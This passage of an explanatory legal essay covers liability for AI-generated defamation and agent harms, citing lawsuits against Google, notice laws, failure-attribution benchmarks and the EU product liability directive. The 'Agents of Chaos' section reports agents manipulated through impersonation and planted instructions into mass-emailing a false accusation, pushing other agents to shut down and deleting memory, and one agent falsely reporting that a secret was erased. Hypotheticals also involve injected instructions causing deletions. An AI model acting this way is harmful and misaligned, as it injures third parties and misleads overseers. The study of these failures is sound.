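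Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely on an output in which Google's AI supposedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. This is much weaker evidence than the letters, because a language model's output is not a reliable source on its developers' motives, and a leading question can easily produce such an admission.

Possibility was enough because Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could conceivably win. Federal courts require a plausible claim, which is a higher standard. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026), describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of malice.

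Google also relied on its warnings that AI makes mistakes, and on the Walters case in Georgia, where similar warnings had helped OpenAI. Adams would not consider the warnings yet, because nothing before the court established which users had seen them. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he told Google that its output about him was false.

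Google's third argument, about damages, was that Adams should apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume that a defamatory statement caused harm. Adams found that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was sufficient even under Tennessee law.

The ruling leaves open the most basic question, whether an AI output "can be defamatory". Google assumed for this motion that it can, and Adams took no position. Google also did not raise Section 230. Starbuck can now ask for Google's internal records to find out who read his letters and what they did.

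### Wolf River and Keene

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, resembles S more because it is a business that says it lost contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but there had been no such lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer who ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false.

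Wolf River sued in March 2025. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of posts on such lawsuits, has no later entry on the case.

Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it may have to prove only negligence. S would probably be in the same position in an American court. A complaint is less essential to a negligence claim, but it still helps, because a reasonable company takes more care with a statement once somebody has challenged it.

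Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 can't protect this kind of claim, which existed nowhere before an AI wrote it. Baughman represents Starbuck, so the argument also serves a client. The argument would not help S, because a web page did make the claim. S is closer to the plaintiffs in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), who allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents. A complaint about that kind of error can include both the document and the summary, which anyone can compare in a few minutes.

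James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews continued to make false claims about him after he complained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he told Google in May 2025 that the overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and he complained again after late June. Google allegedly apologized in private for an unknown error. On 15 June 2026, another overview allegedly repeated the claim, and others that summer and autumn allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If these allegations are true, Google failed to keep out the exact claim it had apologized for. The later descriptions raise a different problem, because a complaint about a life sentence doesn't give Google notice that its AI will also falsely call him a drug and gun dealer.

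### When a complaint becomes knowledge

A company has *actual knowledge* if someone there knows that a statement is false or that content is unlawful. It has *constructive knowledge* if it has information from which a reasonable person would have realized this, which is enough to make a bookseller liable. Actual malice is harder to prove because even recklessness requires that the publisher itself seriously doubted the statement, not just that a more careful publisher would have.

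A letter shows that the recipient knew someone disputed the claim, but not that the recipient believed the letter. People often deny true accusations, and American courts don't treat a bare denial as proof that a publisher knew the claim was false. So a letter to O, like one to T in Germany, would carry much more weight if S enclosed the prosecutor's confirmation that there is no investigation.

A chatbot writes a new answer every time someone asks, so each answer after a complaint is arguably a new publication by a company that has been warned. A newspaper that discovers a mistake after printing, by contrast, has not knowingly published a falsehood. Starbuck is probably suing only over statements made after his letters because Google had been warned by then.

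### What the notice laws require

Arguments about what a company knew are slow and expensive, so legislators have tried to avoid some of them by specifying what a complaint must contain and what the recipient must then do.

The best-known example is section 512 of the US copyright act, which dates from 1998. It protects hosts and search engines from damages for their users' infringements if they follow a procedure:

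1. The copyright owner sends a notice to the service's registered contact. It identifies the work and the location of the copy, and the sender declares under penalty of perjury that they are entitled to act for the owner.
2. The service removes the copy or the link "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of hours.
3. If a host has removed the copy, the person who uploaded it can object. The host then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.
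4. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice or an objection can be liable for the damage it causes.

A host can also lose its protection even if no one has sent it a notice, if it knows about an infringing copy, or about facts that make the infringement apparent, and leaves the copy up. Section 512 covers only copyright, so S couldn't use it against a false accusation.

In the European Union, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content but applies only to hosts. A notice must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. It gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The page about S would be a difficult case unless S supplied evidence. The host must decide in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, again with no fixed deadline. S should also use the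 right form, since Google told the publishers in the Munich case to resubmit a complaint they had emailed.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 does set a deadline for intimate images published without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith and gives the uploader no procedure for objecting, so a platform has a strong incentive to comply with a doubtful request.

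Two Supreme Court rulings limit liability based on knowledge alone when no such statute applies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their services. The court unanimously held that this knowledge wasn't enough, because aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and the companies' recommendation software had treated the group's posts like anyone else's. A company that gave terrorists special help could still be liable.

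The second ruling involved far more specific complaints. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. To show this, the copyright owner must prove that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine Justices agreed on the result, and seven joined the opinion, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026).

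Cox gives providers less reason to respond to copyright notices, because a provider that ignores them is now less likely to be liable. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie still expects most companies to keep following the section 512 procedure as extra protection.

If S tried to hold T responsible for helping the page's author, T could cite both rulings. Neither would help O much, because they concern liability for someone else's wrong, and O's assistant wrote and sent the email itself.

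### What there is to take down

Notice laws work best when the unlawful content is at one address. In a pipeline, the same claim can be in several places, and each company controls only some of them. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has already decided to act.

| Where the problem is | Who can act | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source page | Its author or the website's host | Minutes | Copies on other sites and in search indexes |
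| T's index entry | T | Minutes to hours | The page itself and other search engines' entries |
| A tool's listing in a directory | The directory's operator | Minutes | Copies of the tool that people have installed |
| The assistant's stored memory | O, or the buyer if O provides a way to edit it | Minutes, if O can find the entry | Emails already sent and other agents' memories |
| A model's tendency to repeat a claim | M by retraining; M or O by filtering outputs | Days for a filter, weeks or more for retraining | New wordings and related false claims |

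Removing a tool's listing would do nothing for S, because T's tool works properly. It is the right remedy for a package like postmark-mcp.

Some assistants save notes for later conversations, and these notes are easy to overlook. If O's assistant saved "S is under investigation for fraud", it could repeat the claim months after the page and the index entry had disappeared. O can delete the note quickly only if it recorded which page the note came from. Otherwise, O has to search every customer's stored notes for different wordings of the claim.

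A model's tendency to repeat a claim is the hardest thing to remove. Starbuck and Wolf River both allege that the AI invented the accusations, so there may be no page to take down. In a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh proposed that AI companies block specific false statements after receiving notice of them. This is a sensible minimum and might have stopped the riot claim about Starbuck from appearing four times. Such a filter is less useful against the nine accusations of sexual misconduct, which changed from one answer to the next. Google could stop its AI from discussing Starbuck's alleged crimes at all, but that would also hide any true report of a crime. Still, only the company that runs the system can try to fix the problem, as Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) points out about the Munich ruling.

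M has nothing of this kind to remove in S's case, because its model did not learn the claim about S in training. The claim first reached the model in the text that O passed along. If M later trained a new model on a copy of the page, that model could learn the claim, which is another reason to remove the page early.

### A letter from S, before and after the emails

Suppose S had found the page a week before the buyer's request and sent T its address with the prosecutor's letter. An employee at T could have checked the letter and removed the index entry the same day. The assistant would probably have found nothing, and an hour's work would have kept S from losing a contract worth 100,000 euros. This makes notice rules attractive. T has to investigate only the page that S identified, not every page on the internet. If T ignored the letter, S would have a reasonable claim in Germany. In the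 United States, Section 230 would probably still protect T, as it protected America Online from Zeran.

But T can't be sure that S is honest. A supplier that really is under investigation has an even stronger reason to demand the removal of a page that says so, and it can forge a prosecutor's letter. If T removes whatever companies complain about, buyers lose warnings they need. In copyright cases, the uploader's right to object is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the uploader is willing to come forward. The author of the page about S is missing, and an employee who exposes a real fraud anonymously can't risk answering.

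O has better options than removal. If S had written to O, O could have required a person to approve any message from its assistant that accused S of a crime. It could also have told the assistant to mention that S disputes the claim. O could do either without deciding who was right, and the buyer could still read the page. A false complaint would take someone at O a few minutes to handle and would not suppress anything. A law on notices to companies that run agents should probably require a step like these first, and removal only if the evidence is good.

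A letter to M would accomplish less. M doesn't know which of its customers' assistants will look into S. M could filter accusations against S out of every customer's output, but that would also hide them from a bank checking S for fraud or a journalist writing about S.

If S learns of the accusation only from an angry customer, the 200 emails have already gone out. Even the 48 hours allowed by the Take It Down Act would be far too slow, since O's software can send that many messages in seconds. O can still send a correction, and unlike a newspaper, it knows who received the original. It could reach all 200 people within minutes of checking S's evidence, perhaps before the customer had signed with someone else. Wolf River's customer left despite the chief executive's reassurance, but a correction from O, which sent the accusation, should be more convincing than S's own denial. O would also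 have a legal reason to send it. Adams notes that courts have sometimes treated a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice.

If the correction came too late to save the contract, a rule that makes O liable only for what it does after a complaint would give S no compensation for the original emails. To recover the 100,000 euros, S would have to show that O was already at fault when the emails went out.

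## Experiments that try to trace a failure to one agent

To show that O was at fault when the emails went out, S needs someone to establish what each part of the pipeline did. With one assistant and one search tool, a short log might be enough. But many systems now divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer. One agent's mistake can pass through the others before a person notices it. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent responsible. The best models now identify the right agent most of the time, but they are much worse at finding the step where the run went wrong. That step matters in court because it shows what information the agent had at the time.

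### Naming the agent and the step

Much of this research uses Who&When, a collection of 184 logs that a team from Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions published in 2025. Each log records a group of agents failing at a task. Human experts read the log and marked one agent as responsible and one step (a single turn by one agent) as decisive. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logs average nine steps for automatically assembled teams and 29 for hand-built teams.

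The original experiments had a model look for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, but no method identified the right step in more than 14.2 percent.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model and added its own method, which checks how each agent used the information it received.

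| Method | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 64.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| One step at a time | 57.9% | 39.7% | 55.2% | 27.6% |
| Repeated halving | 59.5% | 45.2% | 56.9% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

Stronger models do better at naming the agent. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 5 about the long logs, it named the right agent 82 percent of the time but the right step only 36 percent of the time. On the short logs, the best commercial model they tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the right step 52 percent of the time. The older Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Opus 5 at naming the step in the long logs, at 39 percent, but all the long-log scores are multiples of 1/28, so the difference is probably a single log.

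Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models hold more information about a failure than their answers show. A simple classifier trained on one model's internal activity found the right step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14 percent of the time. Some of this gap may exist because the classifier was trained on labelled logs and could have learned where errors tend to occur.

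These tools are cheap to run. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's analysis of 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90 in total. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model that identified the right agent in 68 percent of the long logs but the right step in only 29 percent. An engineer can use a tool with that record to decide where to look first, but its results would be weak evidence against a company.

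### Causing a failure and being at fault

The Who&When benchmark counts an error as *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a successful one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adapting to the correction. Several errors in one run can pass this test. The benchmark picks the earliest by convention, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. This helps a programmer who wants one place to start, but the law has no such convention. Two careless drivers can both have caused a crash, and the one who made the first mistake isn't necessarily more to blame.

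Suppose O ran such a tool on its assistant's log. The tool might blame T, because T's result came before the email and the assistant would have had no accusation to send if T had returned an honest page. But T returned the page exactly as its author wrote it. O's most questionable decision was to let the assistant email 200 people without approval, and that decision might not appear in the log because O made it before the buyer typed anything.

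In this sense, an event causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Fault also requires that someone should have acted differently, given what they knew and could do. Even with a perfect attribution tool, a court would still have to decide whether anyone was at fault.

Guo and colleagues come closer to the legal question by distinguishing an agent that introduces an error from one that faithfully passes it on. In their example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. BLADE also treats adopting a claim without verifying it as a possible new error. By that standard, O's assistant did more than pass on the page if it presented an unsigned accusation as an established fact. These checks improved step-level accuracy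 by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, whereas only tracing which steps depended on which gave mixed results.

Experts disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three AI specialists marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16 percent were marked by all three, and 56 percent were marked by just one. One specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at tracing failures than they are, because they accepted only one answer.

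They have a point, but their figures probably overstate the disagreement about what mattered most. The specialists didn't have to choose a single decisive step, so one who also marked minor mistakes would lower the measured agreement without disputing the main cause. Still, in a lawsuit over a long log, each side could probably find an honest expert to support its position.

Researchers can avoid this dispute by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run, then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. BLADE found the decisive step in 81 percent of the inserted failures in a system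 called Magentic-One, but in 31 percent of Who&When's long logs, which come from the same system. Length explains some of the difference, since BLADE's score fell to 56 percent on inserted failures with more than seven agent steps.

Replaying a run could also help settle whether O's assistant sent the emails because of the planted order or because of the fraud claim alone. O could rerun the request many times with the order deleted and the claim left in. If the assistant still emailed everyone in most runs, the claim alone was probably enough. O would need the exact text the model received and the same version of the model, which M may have withdrawn by then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that logs like those in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it saw, so such a log would not be enough for a replay.

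### Six agents and twenty researchers

Who&When's agents failed without anyone deliberately deceiving them, but deception was a large part of the experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The team set up six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose add-on directory attackers had filled with malware. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, control of their own virtual machines and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers from the lab and its circle of collaborators spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents largely resisted.

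One case, which took place after the two weeks, is very similar to S's. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and claimed that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The researcher told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list, and several people wrote to ask about it within minutes. It failed to post on Moltbook only because of an unrelated suspension. (The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation had no real victim.)

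Ash also passed on harmful content from a document. Another researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the text and later added invented holidays, each with its own instructions. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

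When a researcher asked one of the agents to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents, it decoded the instructions, recognized an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image.

Two other cases show the risk of relying on an agent's own account to reconstruct events. Ash reset its email program to erase a stranger's secret and reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the message in the mailbox. Later, someone copied the owner's display name, opened a new private chat and got Ash to delete its memory files, including records of its dealings with people. A useful log therefore has to record what the software did, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

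Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault for the email reset lies with the stranger who requested it, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the OpenClaw developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, or the company that trained the model. They don't choose one, and conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". They add that it becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. At a minimum, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists and what it can't achieve.

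That conclusion combines the problem of establishing what happened with the problem of deciding who should answer for it. The lab could establish most of the facts because it controlled the machines and kept full logs of the Discord conversations, but responsibility remained unclear. In the Harasha case, the person who lied to Ash was obviously at fault, and the open question is whether anyone else was too.

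One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a small study like this can't show how common it is. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Ash was involved in most of the cases above, so they also don't show whether the main problem was the Kimi K2.5 model, the early version of OpenClaw or the lab's generous permissions. But a court deciding what O should have foreseen doesn't need a precise rate. After February 2026, O could hardly argue that nobody had imagined an assistant sending a false accusation to all its contacts.

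### When an agent picks another company's agent

Suppose O's assistant had instead passed the web search to a research agent from company R, which then used T's search tool. O's software found R's agent in a directory while the buyer was waiting. Nobody at O chose R, and perhaps nobody there had heard of it.

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that liability law isn't ready for chains of AI agents from different companies, because the law assumes that a person authorized a particular AI system and that its developer is identifiable. She thinks three established doctrines are hard to apply when these agents choose one another.

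Her first example is the law on component parts, which helps courts divide responsibility between the company that assembles a product and those that supply its parts. That law assumes that someone selected the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether O "assembled" a product that included R's agent, although O never specified R. But O could hardly say that no person made any relevant choice, because it decided to let its software pick from a directory and could have limited the choice to companies it had checked.

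She also considers *respondeat superior*, an employer's liability for what its employees do. In her view, the chain of authorization breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's. California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but she notes that the law doesn't settle which of several companies this rule should bind. Her reading of the employer rule is too strict, because an employer can be liable for acts it never specifically approved if they fall within the employee's job. O has a better argument by analogy with independent contractors. Someone who hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness, but can be liable for choosing the contractor carelessly.

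Srinivasan is most persuasive on joint liability. To hold several companies liable, S has to show what each one contributed, and Srinivasan says most systems don't keep the necessary records of what their agents exchange. Suppose an anonymous page accused S of fraud, and the 200 emails repeated the accusation without the word "anonymous". R's agent could have left the word out of its report, or O's assistant could have dropped it afterwards, and the emails would look the same either way.

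Joint and several liability would make this less urgent for S, but S must first prove a case against O. Without joint and several liability, a missing record could cost S most of its money.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents. The log would record which agent acted, who developed that agent, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. Finally, she calls for legislation on how to divide liability, possibly with a presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer.

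### Identity, tracing and what they cost

The technical groundwork for this is unfinished. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with agent identity, authorization and security as priorities. Srinivasan also describes a NIST concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. When she wrote in June, this work was still preparatory, and no law required companies to use the results. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium was working on open standards for how agents identify and find one another.

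Ash's case shows that identity checks are useful but difficult. When the impostor used the owner's display name in the original chat, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to obey. In the new private chat, it relied on the name. A verified identity would have prevented that mistake. With one, O would have known whom to sue, but not whether R's agent was competent or honest.

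Work on logs is further along. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published conventions for recording an agent's actions, tool calls and decisions. They build on *distributed tracing*, in which a request carries an identifier from one program to the next. Each program records its own work under that identifier, so an engineer can later put the records in order. This is routine within one company, but across companies R would have to pass the identifier on, keep its records and hand them over after a dispute. A technical standard can't compel R to do that, which is why Srinivasan wants a legal requirement.

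The most obvious drawback of such a requirement is the risk to privacy. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent gave a stranger emails containing a Social Security number and a bank account number. A full handoff log would have created another copy of the emails that someone could steal. Keeping such logs would also conflict with arrangements such as OpenAI's zero data retention. Deleting the logs after a short time would reduce the risk, but S may not hear about the emails until the logs are gone.

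A complete log could also reveal secrets to the other companies in the chain, such as O's standing instructions, R's methods and the buyer's plans. Each company could instead keep its own text and give its neighbours only a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the text. Changing even a comma in the text changes the code. If a court later ordered R to produce its report on S, O could check the report against the code it received at the time.

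This would also partly address the third problem, that the owner of a log may have a reason to change it. R could no longer rewrite its report unnoticed. It could still delete the report, and then the code would prove only that the report had existed. Courts can penalize a party for missing records, as Judge Pitts did in the Forrest case, but that doesn't recover the evidence.

Keeping full records of every exchange between agents would be excessive, since most exchanges harm nobody. Full records are much easier to justify when an agent sends mass email, makes a payment or deletes something, because those actions are rarer and are the ones outsiders are likely to sue over.

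### The records S would need

If S sued, it would need evidence of what each company did and knew, and what losses the emails caused. The row about R applies only if O's assistant delegated the research.

| Record | Who would have it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's standing instructions, tools and mail permissions, with dates | O | Whether O allowed mass email without approval |
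| The buyer's request and anything the buyer approved | O | Whether the buyer asked for a warning to go out |
| The search query and the page as T returned it | O, possibly T | Whether the accusation and the order came from the page |
| The full text sent to the model, the model's version and its replies | O, possibly M for a limited time | Whether the assistant changed the claim, and whether a rerun gives the same result |
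| Messages between O's assistant and R's agent, with proof of R's identity | O and R | Which agent introduced an error |
| The emails, recipients and delivery times | O; each recipient has one email | What people read, and when |
| Earlier complaints, security warnings and test results | O, T, M and R | What each company knew beforehand |
| The lost customer's reasons for leaving | S and the customer | Whether the email caused the loss |

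At the start, S would have only the last of these records, and perhaps a copy of one email. Whether it could get the others depends on the rules of evidence, which the EU's new product liability directive makes more favourable to claimants. The record in the first row could be the most important, because it would show O's own decisions, but a law that required logs only at handoffs between agents would not cover it.

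## The EU product liability directive, California's AB 316 and suppliers' contracts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the rules of evidence that would help S most, but S can't use it. The directive makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause, however careful the manufacturers were. It covers software as well as physical goods, and it lets a court order the manufacturer to hand over its records. The national laws that implement it apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. S can't claim under them because it is a company that lost a contract, and they compensate only human beings, and only for injury, damaged property and lost private data. A consumer whose photographs O's assistant had deleted would have a much better claim.

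### Which losses count

The directive covers only a short list of losses. Under its preamble, other losses, such as purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, can't support a claim by themselves. Victims of these can still sue under other laws.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S's contract worth 100,000 euros | No | S is a company, and the loss is purely financial |
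| Private details that an agent publishes, as in the GitHub test | No | A leak doesn't destroy the data |
| A consumer's deleted photographs | Yes | But not if she can restore them at no cost |
| A freelancer's deleted invoices | No | Data for professional use don't count, even if the use is partly private |
| A laptop for both work and private use | Yes | Only property for exclusively professional use falls outside |
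| Depression after an agent's mistake | Yes, with medical certification | Psychological injury counts if medicine recognizes it |

Under the old rules, consumers bore the first 500 euros of any property damage. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new rules remove this deduction.

The directive would not cover most of the harm in the lawsuits against Meta and Google, because the victims lost money or reputation. Leaving out purely financial loss makes sense, because such losses can spread widely. After one false email about S, S could lose its contract, its suppliers their orders and some of its staff their jobs. A manufacturer that had to pay all of them, even when it had done nothing wrong, could hardly estimate its risk. But an office assistant handles messages, payments and documents and rarely has the chance to injure anyone, so Europe's strictest liability rules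 don't cover the harm it is most likely to do.

### Software is a product, but information is not

Under the EU directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. This includes the more autonomous agents, which Gabison and Xian thought were closer to services than to products. The directive counts both the software's developer and any company that puts its own name on software someone else built as manufacturers.

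Information is not a product, however, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. The Court of Justice had already reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. The newspaper had published a health column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

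If an assistant deletes files, the software itself has clearly caused the damage. Liability is less clear if it passes on a dangerous remedy from a web page and the user tries it. O would cite *Krone* and argue that the program worked and only the information was wrong. The user could answer that people buy an assistant for its answers. The preamble gives this answer some support, because it lists live traffic data in a navigation system as a service that can make a product unsafe. The user's argument seems stronger if the assistant wrote the advice itself, or dropped a warning from the page, than if it quoted the page accurately. O would again have to argue about the difference between quoting and rewriting, as in California and Munich.

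### Whose component is it?

M's model is a *component* of O's assistant. T's search tool is probably a *related service*, which also counts as a component. The directive defines a related service as a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim from the component's manufacturer and from O, provided that the component was integrated into the product within O's *control*.

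O has control if it adds the component itself or agrees to someone else adding it. O does not have control merely because it makes a connection technically possible, recommends a brand or fails to forbid one. This matters for MCP, which lets people connect tools that the orchestrator may never have heard of. O is responsible for defects in T's search tool if O ships the assistant with that tool, but probably not for defects in postmark-mcp if a customer finds it on npm and connects it herself. O has a weaker defence when the software picks a tool while running, because O built the software to make that choice and so seems to have consented to it.

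The rule gives O a reason to leave the choice of tools to its customers, which is unfortunate because O can usually judge a tool better than they can. O could still be liable if it does this. A court assessing the assistant must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, so an assistant that trusts every connected tool could itself be defective.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. The exemption probably doesn't cover a free tool that supports a paid business. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, thinks this is true of free downloads from a company's website but isn't certain.

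Tool directories face less risk of liability. If the victim can't identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable only after failing for a month to name one or to name its own supplier. The same rule applies to an online platform where consumers make contracts with traders, but only if an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or from a trader under its control. npm doesn't fit that description well, but an official shop that sells all its agent tools under the assistant's brand might.

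### When an agent counts as defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's design and presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and its cybersecurity. A long list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

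In a negligence case, O could argue that nobody can prevent prompt injection completely. The closest defence in the directive is narrower, because it protects a manufacturer only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to *discover* the defect. Prompt injection is well documented, so O could not use this defence, even though nobody has found a complete fix.

O would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfection. The directive partly supports this, because under it a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A court would then probably look at the precautions around the model. Most people expect desktop software to ask before it erases a large folder, or at least to move the files to a recycle bin. An assistant that does neither is less safe than they expect, even if its model resists 97 percent of planted instructions.

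If the claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, will eventually impose many such requirements. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and the main requirements follow in December 2027.

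### A consumer's deleted photographs

Suppose O also sells a home version of its assistant that can manage files. C, a consumer in Germany, buys it in January 2027 and asks it to find out how to free space on her computer. T's search tool returns a page with a planted instruction to erase every picture. The assistant follows it and deletes 15 years of family photographs. C has no backup, and a specialist recovers most of the photographs for 2,000 euros.

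C is a natural person and the photographs were private, so she can claim the 2,000 euros. She can claim for the sentimental value of the lost pictures only if national law compensates such losses. If she had kept her photography business's pictures in the same folder, she could not claim the cost of recovering those.

C would sue O first. She would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that O was careless or intended the assistant to delete the photographs. The directive helps her with this proof in several ways.

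- If she makes her claim plausible, the court can order O to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's permissions and the record of its tool calls. It can require O to compile that evidence into a form she can understand. If O refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle. Erasing every picture during a search for advice may be close enough.
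- If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she may only have to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. She doesn't have to explain how the model works.

O can rebut any of these presumptions. If O doesn't, it is enough for C to show that O's product as a whole was unsafe, so C doesn't need the methods for tracing failures, which perform poorly on long logs.

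The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never kept a log has none to disclose. The preamble partly closes this gap with a presumption that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. But if the law doesn't require one, O might be better off with no log than with a damaging one. The directive also leaves disclosure orders against third parties to national law, so C could have trouble getting M's records unless she sues M as well.

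O's most natural defence is that a criminal wrote the instruction. In many negligence cases, that would at least reduce what O has to pay. Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective, and the preamble mentions the case of someone exploiting a security weakness. Even if a court assigned 70 percent of the blame to the missing criminal, O would still owe C all 2,000 euros.

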